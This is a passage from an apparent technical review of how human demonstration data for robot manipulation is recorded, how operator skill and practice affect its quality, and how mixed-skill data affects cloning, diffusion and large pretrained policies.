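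When operators do feel the contact, leaving it out of the recording causes a different problem. Avdiu and colleagues put sensors in the fingertips and trained policies with and without the sensor data on four real-world tasks. When sorting two boxes by surface texture, the policy with touch data succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. The policy without it succeeded in nine, because it tended to follow the same path for both boxes. When tightening a cap, the policy with touch data succeeded in nine trials and the one without it in three, often letting go after barely turning the cap. Touch data also improved results for fitting a gear (20 successes against seven) and wiping a whiteboard (16 against seven). For these two tasks, the researchers used the measured force to move the recorded target further into the surface, much as Chen and colleagues did in *DexForce*.

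A recording made without a force sensor can still contain information about force if it keeps both the command and the robot's actual position, because resistance makes the robot fall short of its target. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes policies that receive both. One test task is to sort objects that look identical on camera but weigh either 50 or 350 grams.

Recorders also rarely store where the operator was looking. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded operators' gaze with the eye tracker in a VR headset and drew it as a crosshair on the training images. They trained a small network to predict the gaze from the robot's images and the instruction, so the finished policy needed no eye tracker. Across six real-world two-armed tasks, the crosshair raised the policies' average success rate from 26.3% to 56.0%. It made almost no difference to folding a towel (42% and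 44%).

The crosshair gave the finished policy no information beyond the images and the instruction, but it showed which part of the image mattered at each moment. In a task where the robot had to catch a rolling ball, a crosshair on the ball's current position did no better than no crosshair (12% versus 14%). A crosshair on the predicted gaze point reached 52%, apparently because people look ahead to where they will need to act. A crosshair on the ball's calculated future position reached 38%.

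### Handheld grippers and bare hands

Recording without a robot restores the demonstrator's sense of touch, but software still has to convert the recording into robot commands. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) established a widely used design for such recording, a trigger-operated handheld gripper with a camera at the wrist. The robot has the same fingers, with the same camera in the same place, so its images look almost identical to those in the demonstrations.

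A person recorded demonstrations of arranging a cup more than three times as fast with this gripper as with a SpaceMouse. When the task was tossing objects into bins, 15 minutes with the SpaceMouse produced no successful demonstration. However, the demonstrator can see the whole room, while the policy receives only the wrist camera's images. A very wide lens reduces this gap. The policy arranged the cup in all 20 trials with the wide view, but in only 11 when Chi and colleagues cropped the images to the width of a more ordinary camera. Timing also needs adjustment, because a robot's cameras and motors have delays that the handheld gripper lacks. When the researchers compensated for these delays, the policy tossed 87.5% of objects into the correct bin, compared with 57.5% when they did not.

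Contact is harder to convert because handheld recordings, like replayed hand-guided ones, lose the force of a push. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (Surendran, Peri and Watkins, 2026) compared policies trained on handheld and teleoperation data on three contact tasks. The handheld policies succeeded less often: 44% against 84% for routing a rubber ring around pulleys, 13.3% against 63.3% for inserting a pipe, and 10% against 40% for inserting a battery. Increasing the handheld pipe demonstrations from 100 to 328 raised success only to 26.7%.

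Surendran and colleagues also separated the effect of the stored action from that of the person's movement. They built a policy that used handheld data for most of the pulley task and short teleoperated demonstrations for the contact phase, and it succeeded in 76% of trials. When they retrained the contact part on the same demonstrations, but with actual positions instead of commanded ones as the actions, success fell to 20%.

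A person holding a gripper can also make movements that the robot can't follow. Avdiu and colleagues had five people with little experience controlling robots record pick-and-place demonstrations with their device. When they had no picture of the robot, 16 of 50 demonstrations exceeded its joint limits. When a headset showed a virtual robot following the gripper and helped people start from the right pose, only three did.

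Even when a movement is within the robot's reach, the robot's cameras can end up in different positions from the person's. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes this problem for head and wrist cameras and tests a remedy that hides training images according to how much the viewpoints differ. In *ModPack* (2026), using handheld grippers with a head camera cut the time per demonstration from 40 seconds to 20, but the resulting policy succeeded in only six of 20 trials. A policy trained on data from the robot itself succeeded in 12, with fewer than half as many demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the mismatch between person and robot caused the difference, though the policy trained on robot data also had torque readings.

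Video of bare hands needs the most conversion, because software has to replace the hand with a gripper in both the movements and the images. *Hand2Robot* uses a different rule for each of six kinds of grasp to decide where the gripper's two jaws should close, and then renders images of the robot doing the task. In a test with unfamiliar objects, the robot completed 32 of 36 replays with these rules, but only 16 and 15 with two simpler methods that used one rule for every grasp on the same human demonstrations. The system can also estimate grip force from muscle sensors on the forearm. These estimates raised one robot's success rate at putting a pan on a stove and a tomato in the pan from 53% to 73%, but changed little in most other tasks. Conversion can also hide a bad grasp, because the rendered object moves with the gripper in the training example even if the real robot would drop it.

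## Practice, individual skill and crowdsourced operators

Two people can use the same device for the same task and produce recordings of very different quality. Whoever made the worse recording may not have learned the device yet, which more practice would fix. They may be someone who would remain clumsier after any reasonable amount of practice, which calls for another operator or another device. Or they may have misunderstood the task or made little effort, which calls for clearer instructions or a better reason to take care.

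A rough model of practice shows why one short session can't separate these causes. Suppose person p needs this much time on attempt n:

T_p(n) = A_p + B_p e^(−n/τ_p)

A_p is the time the person eventually settles at, B_p is the extra time that practice removes, and τ_p sets how many attempts that takes. Two people who differ on their third attempt may differ in any of these. Only a study that continues until the curves flatten can compare their A_p. Even then, a high A_p could come from low effort, which should change with the pay or the instructions.

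To separate the causes, researchers would need to follow the same people on several devices, in random order, until they stopped improving. They would also have participants do the task by hand, because improvement there comes from learning the task and not the device. They would randomly vary pay and instructions, and ask participants to state the goal before starting. To connect the results to robot learning, they would train separate policies on each person's early and late recordings. Existing studies usually have only one or two of these features.

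### How quickly newcomers improve

In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), nine surgeons and residents and seven novices did the same eye-surgery task by hand and through a robot. Over four trials, completion time improved by 27 seconds per trial and had not leveled off. The surgeons and residents improved steeply with the robot but not by hand, so their gains came from learning the device. The novices improved at both, so part of their progress was probably learning the task. The gap between robot and hand showed no detectable change on measures governed by the robot's speed limit and joint range. A hardware limit would produce this result, but the researchers caution that they can't rule out a change.

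Learning the task, rather than the interface, may also explain much of the improvement with practice in other studies. In *PUPPET* (2026), 30 adults repeated a task through a VR interface, a flat-screen interface and in person, and completion times fell sharply in all three conditions.

*Mobile ALOHA* (2024) introduced a wheeled robot with two arms and tested how quickly people learned to teleoperate it. Eight computer science students, four of whom had never teleoperated a robot, played with it for three minutes, watched an expert do each task and then did it five times themselves. Their average time for wiping up wine fell from 46 to 28 seconds, and for a task with a cabinet from 75 to 36 seconds, which was close to the expert's speed. The paper's policies learned from two expert operators, so the study doesn't show whether the students' fifth attempts would have made good training data.

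Improvement can continue for much longer. In *TeleopLab* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), six students used their phones to steer a distant robot arm, which loaded plastic specimens into a strength-testing machine. The average time per measurement fell from about 140 seconds during the first ten trials to about 80 seconds by the time students had completed 30. A study that stopped after five attempts would have missed most of this improvement.

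Some parts of a task also take longer to learn than others. In *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026), novices attempted 20 exchanges of a surgical instrument. They quickly became faster at attaching and detaching it, but the time they took to move the whole robot into position showed no clear trend. These times come only from successful attempts, so they don't reflect any improvement in success rate.

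Success rates can also rise quickly. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), operators had to line up a virtual marker with a physical one. Fewer than half succeeded in the first two runs. After two more trials, 85% succeeded with a guide that showed only the end of the path, and all succeeded when the guide also showed points along the way. The guided runs always came after the unguided ones, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

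### Differences that remain after practice

Brief training narrows the gap between newcomers and experts. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) reports a test of the team's system on 32 people who had never used it. Of the 18 who received no training, seven needed someone to reset a bottle they were handling. Of the 14 who had practiced for ten minutes, two dropped a bottle. Three team members dropped none and finished in 70 seconds on average, about half the time of the trained group.

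In *OPEN TEACH* (2024), a study of a VR system for controlling robot arms and hands, fifteen newcomers averaged 76% of an expert's success rate and took 2.25 times as long. Differences between newcomers can also remain large after practice. In the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, individual success rates had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points among novices who saw the ordinary robot hand, compared with eight among experts.

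These studies don't establish that the differences last. Experts have usually practiced for far longer than any of the novices, who were probably still improving when the studies ended. Differences may also come from practice with something else. *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026) put all participants through a structured course before the experiment because experience with games, VR and robots might affect how well they controlled the robot.

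A better interface can matter as much as experience. *SPOT* (2026) compares a new interface for controlling a humanoid robot with two others, called Ego and Exo. Seven novices using SPOT were faster than three experienced operators using Ego on all four tasks. In the task where an object dropped unexpectedly, the novices averaged 21.3 seconds and the experienced operators 23.9. But the experienced operators were faster when both groups used the same interface. These averages are only a rough guide because the experienced group had three people.

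### Three newcomers and a wooden cube

For a comparison in *Hand2Robot*, three adults aged 28 to 85 taught a robot to pick up a wooden cube and drop it into a bowl. They used a SpaceMouse, then a VR controller and finally their bare hands, with a phone on a headband recording the hand movements. None had used either controller before. They practiced for 15 minutes and then recorded 20 demonstrations with each interface, resting for at least half an hour between sessions.

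The researchers trained one policy for each combination of person and interface, nine in total, and ran each policy 30 times on a real robot. Policies trained on the bare-hand recordings succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with 45.6% for the SpaceMouse and 12.2% for the VR controller. Every participant's best policy came from their bare-hand recordings. The three bare-hand policies also had similar success rates, whereas success rates for each of the other two interfaces varied widely from person to person.

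The most natural explanation is that everyone has had a lifetime of practice with their own hands and only 15 minutes with the controllers. People who learn at different speeds would have very different skill levels after 15 minutes, even if they all eventually became equally good. But the participants also differed greatly in age, and some might have remained poor operators even with more practice. A single session per device can't show which explanation is right. Training also adds some uncertainty, because a second policy trained on the same 20 demonstrations might have scored differently.

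The fixed order favored bare hands, since participants had already practiced the task with two other interfaces. The order doesn't explain why the VR controller did worse than the SpaceMouse, because participants used the VR controller second, after the SpaceMouse. That result is also surprising because the newcomers in Zhou and colleagues' study did at least as well with VR, though they were performing tasks and not producing data for a policy.

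The training data also differed in other ways. The controllers recorded the robot's own actions, while the bare-hand data consisted of converted movements and computer-generated images. The researchers expanded each set of 20 bare-hand demonstrations to 100 by changing the camera position and lighting in the generated images, but describe no such step for the controller data. The comparison is therefore between three complete ways of producing training data, and the operator's skill is only one part of each.

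In another experiment in the same paper, expert users recorded the cube task with their bare hands, and the resulting policy succeeded in 96.7% of trials on the same robot. The average for untrained people was only ten points lower. The paper has no matching expert recordings with the SpaceMouse or VR controller, so it doesn't show whether those methods work well once the operator has learned the device. The study also covers only one simple task, so it can't show whether bare-hand recording would still do better on more delicate tasks.

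*FOMI* (2026), which presents an interface with force feedback, avoids order effects by randomizing the sequence of interfaces and tasks. Three novices each completed three ten-minute sessions with every interface on all four tasks. However, the researchers averaged the number of successful demonstrations over the three sessions, which hides how much the novices improved from one session to the next.

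### Remote operators with phones

Crowdsourcing spreads the work over many people, most of whom have never controlled a robot. *RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) was an early platform for this. Operators moved an iPhone to control a simulated robot arm, which they watched in a web browser while the simulation ran on a remote server. In a test with eight students, sorting objects into bins took an average of 90 seconds with the phone and 79 with a VR controller, a difference that was not statistically significant. It took 113 seconds with a 3D mouse (a device like the SpaceMouse) and 151 with a keyboard.

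The researchers then hired remote contractors, who recorded 3,224 demonstrations of sorting objects and fitting nuts onto pegs. The researchers kept only the successful ones. The paper gives their total as 2,218, but its counts for the two tasks add up to 2,318, so the share discarded was either 31% or 28%. The contractors' successful sorting demonstrations took 147 seconds on average, much longer than the students had needed with the same kind of phone. In a separate set of tests, the students averaged 106 to 114 seconds, even when the researchers slowed the connection. The contractors may have had less practice, taken less care or had worse connections than those the researchers simulated. Students in California took 28 seconds longer to sort objects when they used a server in China than when they used one in Oregon.

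The study did not vary payment or instructions, so it can't show how either affected quality. It also did not test whether a robot could copy the contractors. The learning algorithm used their demonstrations mainly as starting points for trial-and-error learning. Researchers later used the platform to collect the robomimic datasets, which include demonstrations from operators of different skill levels.

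Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, moved the platform to physical robots. In one week, 54 remote users recorded 2,144 demonstrations totalling 111 hours. Each user had a five-minute tutorial and an hour of supervised recording, and could then continue unsupervised. The tasks were searching a cluttered bin for particular objects, flattening a piece of laundry and building the tallest possible tower from cups and bowls.

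Users completed the search and laundry tasks faster as they gained experience. They moved their phones about as far as before but rotated them more, which suggests that they had learned to turn the gripper as part of the movement. A newcomer's early recordings can therefore differ from their later ones in motion as well as speed. Part of the trend may come from which users kept recording, because faster users could fit more demonstrations into the hour and struggling users may have stopped when the supervised part ended. Average times also differed greatly between users.

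In the tower task, by contrast, nearly everyone used the full five minutes. The instruction to build as high as possible gave people a reason to continue, so the length of a recording reflected persistence and was a poor measure of skill. The researchers therefore left this task out of their analysis of learning.

They also tried behavioral cloning on the laundry data. A policy trained on the whole dataset failed, but they had some success using only the segments in which the arm moved to a corner of the towel and lifted it. They attribute the failure to the variety of strategies, since some people dragged the towel flat and others folded back one side at a time. The dataset also mixed skilled and unskilled users and early and late attempts, and the experiment did not separate the effects of strategy, skill and practice.

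*COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training improves crowdsourced recordings. It describes a newer platform that works with phones, VR headsets, 3D mice and keyboards. The researchers randomly assigned six people to complete a training course and six to start without one. The course began with moving the gripper to a target and rotating it into alignment, then added time limits and tracing progressively thinner lines. Each person then used two of the four devices on four simulated tasks, including making coffee and assembling three pieces.

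People who had taken the course restarted their attempts less often and finished faster with all four devices. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better operators chose to train, though with six people per group, chance could still have put more of them in one group. The reported p-value for completion time, below 0.0001, overstates the certainty. Given the paper's test statistic, a comparison of 12 people's averages would have produced a larger p-value, so the test must have treated repeated demonstrations by the same person as independent. The result shows that training helped, but the untrained group had less time with the devices, and an equal amount of free practice might have helped as much.

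### Volunteers in a café

Members of the public, unlike contractors, may not want to do the assigned tasks. In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot with leader arms in a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card use it. The tutorial, shown on a tablet, took less than a minute because people in earlier trials had wanted to start immediately rather than read instructions. The tasks involved sweets, which users could keep if the robot delivered them.

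The robot attracted 231 users, who recorded 817 episodes. They spent 54% of the time on the set tasks, 10% on the tutorial and 36% on whatever they liked. One user picked up a sweet as instructed and then tried to make the robot unwrap it. A policy trained on that recording would be trained on a competent grasp followed by unrelated actions that were not caused by unfamiliarity or poor coordination.

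To separate play from poor performance, the researchers scored every moment of every episode. Play scored 0. Work on a task scored 3 if it was smooth and needed at most two retries, 2 if it needed up to four retries or contained a slight error, such as grabbing two sweets, and 1 if it was worse. Using the opposite arm from the expert also scored 1, so the score partly measures resemblance to the expert.

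Rewards affected which tasks people chose. When two tasks were equally difficult, users spent twice as long on the one that offered the more popular sweet. When the sweet was the same, they chose to spend about four times as long on getting it from a sealed bag as on picking it from an open bin, apparently because the harder task was more interesting. These comparisons measure the amount of data, not its quality, so they don't show that a better reward makes people more careful.

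Users who looked at the leaderboard recorded more demonstrations, and better ones on average. Competition might explain this, but people who were already keen or doing well were probably more likely to look. Leaderboard points also depended on whether users marked their own attempts as successful, which gave them a reason to judge those attempts leniently.

People who completed the tutorial smoothly tended to produce better demonstrations later, though the relationship was loose. The researchers suggest using the tutorial as a first screen. Self-ratings were less useful. People who rated the robot's control poorly tended to produce poor data, but those who rated it highly produced data of every quality.

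The researchers also tested whether the café data helped train policies. They trained policies on expert demonstrations alone, on a mixture of expert and café data, or on the mixture and then on expert data alone. The mixture included all task-related café data, regardless of score. The table gives each policy's success rate at picking one sweet from a bin over 40 trials.

| Sweet | Expert data only | Mixed data | Mixed, then expert |
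|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew, first setup | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Tootsie Roll | 42.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Hershey's Kiss | 20.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Hi-Chew, later setup | 20.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |

Simply adding the café data made three of the four policies worse. Finishing training with expert data clearly helped in the last two rows, but in the first two the results differed from those with expert data alone by only one or two trials. No policy fully completed either of two longer tasks. Café data helped the policy get further with the sealed bag but made it worse at a task with a sweet dispenser, where the recordings were especially varied. The researchers did not train a policy on only the highest-scoring café data, so it is unclear how much of the harm screening would have prevented.

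### Training and screening in larger collections

Many projects require people to practice before they contribute, to avoid beginners' mistakes. For *IMBench* (2026), a collection of tests for robot manipulation, ten operators each began by completing 50 to 60 practice demonstrations of every task. A reviewer then rated each episode from 1 to 5 and discarded those rated below 4. All ten operators were men aged 21 to 34 at a university, so the project provides little evidence of how much practice older or less technical operators would need.

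Practice doesn't prevent tiredness or lapses of attention. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a large dataset from two-armed robots, rotated its operators in shifts to limit fatigue. Quality-control staff watched the recordings and checked each one against 12 criteria, including accidental contact and irregular motion.

Rejection rates from different projects are hard to compare because they depend on the rejection rule as much as on the operators. Agarwal and colleagues used COBALT to collect 6,746 demonstrations from more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries. They trained only on demonstrations in the 50th percentile for path length, which removed roughly half. Their best policies succeeded in every trial of a simple lifting task and 94% of trials of a tidying task, but only 12% of trials of a long kitchen task. They did not train on the unfiltered data for comparison, so these results don't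 show whether the filter helped.

At the other extreme, *Visible Touch* (2026) kept 397 of 400 demonstrations recorded with a phone, rejecting three in which the operator had paused the robot and never carried out the task. It also tried reviewing the recordings for success, but dropped the review because it left shorter, "less recoverable" trajectories. Longer recordings presumably contained more of the corrections that can teach a policy to recover from an error. A strict screen or a limit on path length can remove these corrections along with the clumsy attempts.

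Screening only for success can also affect how people practice. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, point out that novices often complete a task with repeated corrections or with the robot close to its joint limits. If they hear only that they succeeded, they have no reason to change how they move, and further practice may make the habit more consistent.

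## What mixed-skill data does to a learned policy

A project that collects recordings from many people usually ends up with a mixed-skill dataset, which pools demonstrations from operators of different proficiency. Standard behavioral cloning weights every recorded action equally, whether it came from an expert or from a newcomer still learning the controls. Poor control can then affect the policy in several ways.

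### How poor control enters a policy

Suppose that at one particular state a skilled operator always moves the gripper forward by 2 cm. At the same state, a hesitant operator commands 0 or 2 cm equally often. If both contribute the same amount of data, three out of every four recorded actions are 2 cm and the fourth is 0. A common form of behavioral cloning looks for the single prediction â with the smallest average squared error:

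¾(2 − â)² + ¼(0 − â)²

The average squared error is lowest at 1.5 cm, the mean of the recorded actions, though neither operator ever commanded that value. The error is 0.75 there and 1.0 at the skilled operator's 2 cm, so a larger network or longer training would not move the prediction toward 2 cm.

In open space, this only makes the robot a little slow. If the gripper needs the full 2 cm to get its fingers around a handle, it closes too early and misses. Averaging does the most damage when demonstrators choose opposite actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because the average path leads straight into the obstacle. Two experts can disagree this way, so the problem isn't limited to differences in skill.

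The hesitant operator also contributes more data per demonstration, because they stay at the same state until they move. They record an average of two actions there, one pause and one 2 cm move, while the skilled operator records only the 2 cm move. With equal numbers of demonstrations, the prediction falls to the mean of 2, 2 and 0, or 1.33 cm.

A policy can avoid outputting the average action by learning a probability for each action, which in the equal-data case is 75% for 2 cm and 25% for 0 cm. If it picks actions with those probabilities, every movement is one that somebody demonstrated, but the robot pauses as often as the demonstrators did, and the gripper still advances 1.5 cm per step on average.

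Pauses in demonstrations can also cause a policy to get stuck. During a pause, the recorder stores a run of nearly identical observations, each paired with no movement. A policy that learns to stay still in that state keeps getting nearly the same observation, so it may remain still. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that two older types of policy, which predicted one action at a time, often got stuck on real robots unless the researchers removed idle actions from the training data.

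Policies also learn unnecessary movements from demonstrations. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, to transfer blocks with two arms. The team trained four versions on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. From the 0% version to the 80% version, the average wrist path grew by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and by 19.4 cm when the policy ran, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. It reproduced only 45% of the extra jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. This is probably because jitter, unlike detours, cancels out across recordings.

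The robot took 32.6 seconds to complete the transfer, up from 25.3. It reversed direction about three times as often, but pauses longer than 0.3 seconds showed no consistent trend. The experiment covered one task and one model, and these measurements cover the robot's motion, not its failure rate.

Some pauses that look like hesitation depend on what the operator has already done. An operator may stop above a peg, check the alignment and then go down. The camera image can be the same before and after the check, so a policy that receives only the current image can't distinguish the moment to wait from the moment to descend. A recurrent policy carries memory from one step to the next, so it can distinguish them. It may also be able to infer from the last few steps whether the current movement is brisk or cautious, and continue in the same style.

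Finally, slow demonstrations give small errors more time to accumulate. If a policy has a 0.2% chance at each step of drifting into a state that it can't recover from, it gets through 200 steps in 67% of trials but through 400 steps in only 45%. An unsteady operator's corrections can also teach the policy to recover, however, and only experiments can show whether this benefit outweighs the harm.

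### Six operators and six algorithms

The founding experiment is the robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues, who released datasets and software under the same name. Operators used the RoboTurk platform to control simulated robots in four tasks. In Lift, the robot picks up a cube, and in Can, it moves a drink can between bins. In Square, it places a square nut on a rod, which takes more precision. In Transport, two arms take a hammer out of a closed container, pass it from one to the other, and put it in a bin that they first have to clear.

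Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations of every task. Two operators were experienced (labeled "better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). Separately, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task.

The researchers trained six algorithms on the data. Plain cloning predicts the action from the current observation, and recurrent cloning adds a short memory. Hierarchical cloning first predicts a nearby goal and then the actions that lead to it. BCQ and CQL, both offline reinforcement learning methods, use the recorded successes to estimate which actions are worth taking. IRIS combines such estimates with a hierarchical policy.

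The researchers trained each algorithm three times with different random seeds. They tested each policy in 50 simulated trials at regular points during training and kept the best score from each run, so the results are optimistic. Using the last version of the policy, or the one with the lowest error on held-out data, gave success rates 10% to 100% lower in relative terms.

The table gives the policies' average success rates on Square when they received the objects' true positions instead of images.

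| Algorithm | "Better" data | "Worse" data | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 58.7% | 22.0% | 46.7% |
| Recurrent cloning | 66.0% | 39.3% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchical cloning | 61.3% | 44.7% | 65.3% |
| IRIS | 60.0% | 38.7% | 56.7% |
| BCQ | 32.0% | 5.3% | 15.3% |
| CQL | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Adding the same 100 weak demonstrations lowered plain cloning's success rate by 12 points but raised recurrent cloning's by about seven, so whether weak data is harmful depends partly on the learner. The rise is less certain than it looks, because there were only three runs and the recurrent policy's score on the mixture had a spread of 6.2 points. The mixture also contained 200 demonstrations, compared with 100 for each group alone. Plain cloning's drop is more striking because it got worse with twice the data, but the recurrent policy may have gained from the quantity of the added data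 despite its quality.

Plain cloning's success rate also fell on the easier Can task, from 83.3% to 76.0%, when the weak data was added. Recurrent cloning already succeeded in 99.3% of trials with the better data, so the mixture could hardly improve it.

On human data, the offline reinforcement learning method BCQ did much worse than plain cloning, although such methods seem well suited to mixed-skill data because they are designed to tell good actions from bad ones. BCQ did better than cloning on data from partly trained software agents, lifting the cube in 91.3% of trials, compared with 65.3%. In an easier test with human data, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, in which the can ended up outside the bin, from each of 100 starting positions. After training on these pairs, BCQ succeeded in 44.7% of trials, plain cloning in 64.0% and IRIS in 75.3%.

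The researchers also compared the single expert's 200 demonstrations with the full set of 300 from all six operators.

| Task and input | Plain, one expert | Plain, six operators | Recurrent, one expert | Recurrent, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, positions | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Square, images | 62.0% | 46.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Transport, positions | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |
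| Transport, images | 55.3% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 42.0% |

The six-operator data produced the weaker policy in every row, despite containing 100 more demonstrations. Adding memory to the policy nearly closed the gap on Square, but success on Transport from images still dropped by 30 points. On Lift, both kinds of cloning succeeded in every trial with either dataset. Mandlekar and colleagues think the deficit most likely comes from poor demonstrations and the variety of ways people did the task. The comparison can't separate these two causes, because going from one operator to six changes skill, strategy and pace together.

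Another test fits the averaging explanation. The recurrent policy normally predicts a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over actions, which lets it represent distinct choices. When the researchers had it predict a single action instead, performance on the six-operator data fell significantly, with a relative drop of 58% for Transport with object positions.

### What a weak demonstration is worth

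Whether the weak demonstrations were a good addition to Square depends on how much 100 more good ones would have helped. Results from the single expert give a rough estimate. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from the original study, in which recurrent cloning scored 67.3% with half of the expert's 200 demonstrations and 84.0% with all of them. The expert's second hundred therefore added almost 17 points, more than twice what the weak hundred added to the "better" data.

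Guo and colleagues measured this ratio more carefully by training recurrent policies on the "better" and "worse" demonstrations of Square, with eight dataset sizes from 12 to 100 demonstrations and up to 24 seeds. Within robomimic's limit of 25 seconds per trial, the "worse" group needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations to reach the same success rate (95% interval 1.39 to 1.73), or about 62 demonstrations to match 40 from the "better" group.

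Much of that difference came from the time limit. The inexperienced operators' demonstrations lasted nearly twice as long, and 13 of the 100 exceeded the 25-second limit. Policies trained on them were also slow. When Guo and colleagues let the same policies run for 100 seconds, the success rate with 100 weak demonstrations rose from 35% to 52%, while the rate with 100 good ones rose only from 55% to 57%. The exchange rate fell to 1.11 weak demonstrations per good one. Part of the gap that robomimic reported on Square was therefore a difference in speed. Extra time helped much less on Can, where the policies still needed 1.61 times as many weak demonstrations as good ones, down from 1.88.

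Pauses explain little of the slowness. After the researchers removed all moments in which the gripper hardly moved, the weak Square demonstrations were still 1.81 times as long on average as the good ones, down from 1.93. The inexperienced operators were mostly slow while moving, so cutting pauses would not have made their recordings look like an expert's.

Mixing the groups had a further cost. At an exchange rate of 1.55, each weak demonstration is worth 1/1.55, or about 0.65, of a good one. If it kept that value in a half-and-half dataset, the average demonstration there would be worth

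0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.82

of a good one, and the dataset would have to be 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as large as an all-good one. In fact, it had to be about 13% larger than that. The extra cost remained at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. It also remained when the researchers changed the training procedure so that long demonstrations no longer supplied more training examples than short ones.

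With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per trial, policies trained on half good and half weak demonstrations succeeded 47% of the time, against 52% for policies trained on weak demonstrations alone. Differences between the demonstrators can explain this result, but average quality can't, since the mixed data was better on average. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with the two experienced operators. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on either operator's data alone did better than a policy trained on both operators' data, by a margin that would raise a 40% success rate to about 55%.

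These measurements are precise for the four operators they cover, but only two of those operators were inexperienced. The intervals describe variation between training runs, so two other newcomers could produce different results. Many later studies use the robomimic data, which the same people recorded, so agreement among those studies is weaker evidence about newcomers in general than it appears.

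### Diffusion policies and the doubt about averaging

Chi and colleagues tested diffusion policies on the robomimic data in 2023. A diffusion policy can represent several distinct actions for the same observation. If a block can be pushed from the left or the right, the policy can pick one side and keep to it throughout the sequence of actions it predicts. A policy that chooses again at every step may switch between sides and jitter. A predicted sequence can also extend past a pause in a demonstration, so the robot is less likely to get stuck there.

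The table compares two versions of the diffusion policy with the researchers' own run of robomimic's recurrent policy, all using camera images. Each figure is an average over a policy's last ten checkpoints, so it is lower than the score of the best checkpoint.

| Policy | Square, one expert | Square, six operators | Transport, one expert | Transport, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 59% | 38% | 62% | 24% |
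| Diffusion, convolutional | 92% | 84% | 93% | 69% |
| Diffusion, transformer | 90% | 80% | 81% | 50% |

Both diffusion policies did far better than the recurrent one, though they still did worse with the six-operator data than with an expert's. They lost only eight to ten points on Square, but 24 and 31 on Transport. Their advantage over the recurrent policy may not come entirely from how they choose actions, because the diffusion policies commanded positions and the recurrent policy commanded velocities, the setting that worked best for each.

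*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether diffusion policies succeed because they can represent several possible actions, as many researchers had concluded from results like these. On 28 common benchmarks, it compared flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, with policies that used the same networks but were trained with squared error to make a single prediction. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and the flow policies led by more than 5% on only a handful, all of which required high precision.

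At each step, they also drew 64 action sequences from a flow policy and had the robot carry out the mean. If the policy had learned distinct alternatives, the mean should often have been useless, but success fell only from 97% to 95% in a block-pushing task, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% in Tool Hang, where a robot assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. When the researchers looked at individual moments where people could reasonably have acted differently, the policy's actions formed a single cluster. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, likewise found few such alternatives in standard simulation benchmarks, where squared-error policies remained competitive.

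The arithmetic in the 1.5 cm example is still correct, but it matters less if the recorded actions for a given observation are usually close together. Pan and colleagues argue that most of the progress since robomimic comes from network design and predicting action sequences. This could also explain why robomimic's older recurrent network performed so much worse without its mixture of distributions.

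Their evidence on mixed skill is weaker. The Tool Hang data came from a single experienced operator, so averaging within it doesn't show what happens when a newcomer's actions are added. The researchers also replaced the human Tool Hang data with recordings from a policy that always acted the same way in the same situation. The flow policy still led, so variety in the data doesn't fully explain its advantage. But its lead shrank from 20 points (78% versus 58%) to eight (72% versus 64%), so human inconsistency may have accounted for part of the original lead.

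### Large pretrained policies

Vision-language-action models are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. Developers pretrain them on demonstrations of many tasks and often fine-tune them on a smaller set for the target task. The datasets are too large for a single expert to record, so they nearly always combine demonstrations from many operators.

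Even trained operators differ in ways that can hurt a learned policy. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the GO-1 model and a collection of over a million recordings, which skilled operators had made and the collectors had checked. They distinguish between variety in path and variety in pace. Two people may reach around an object on different sides, which gives the policy two useful strategies, or they may follow the same path at different speeds. Over a 16-step prediction, an operator who moves 2 cm per step travels 32 cm and one who moves 1 cm per step travels 16 cm, although both follow the same path from the same starting image.

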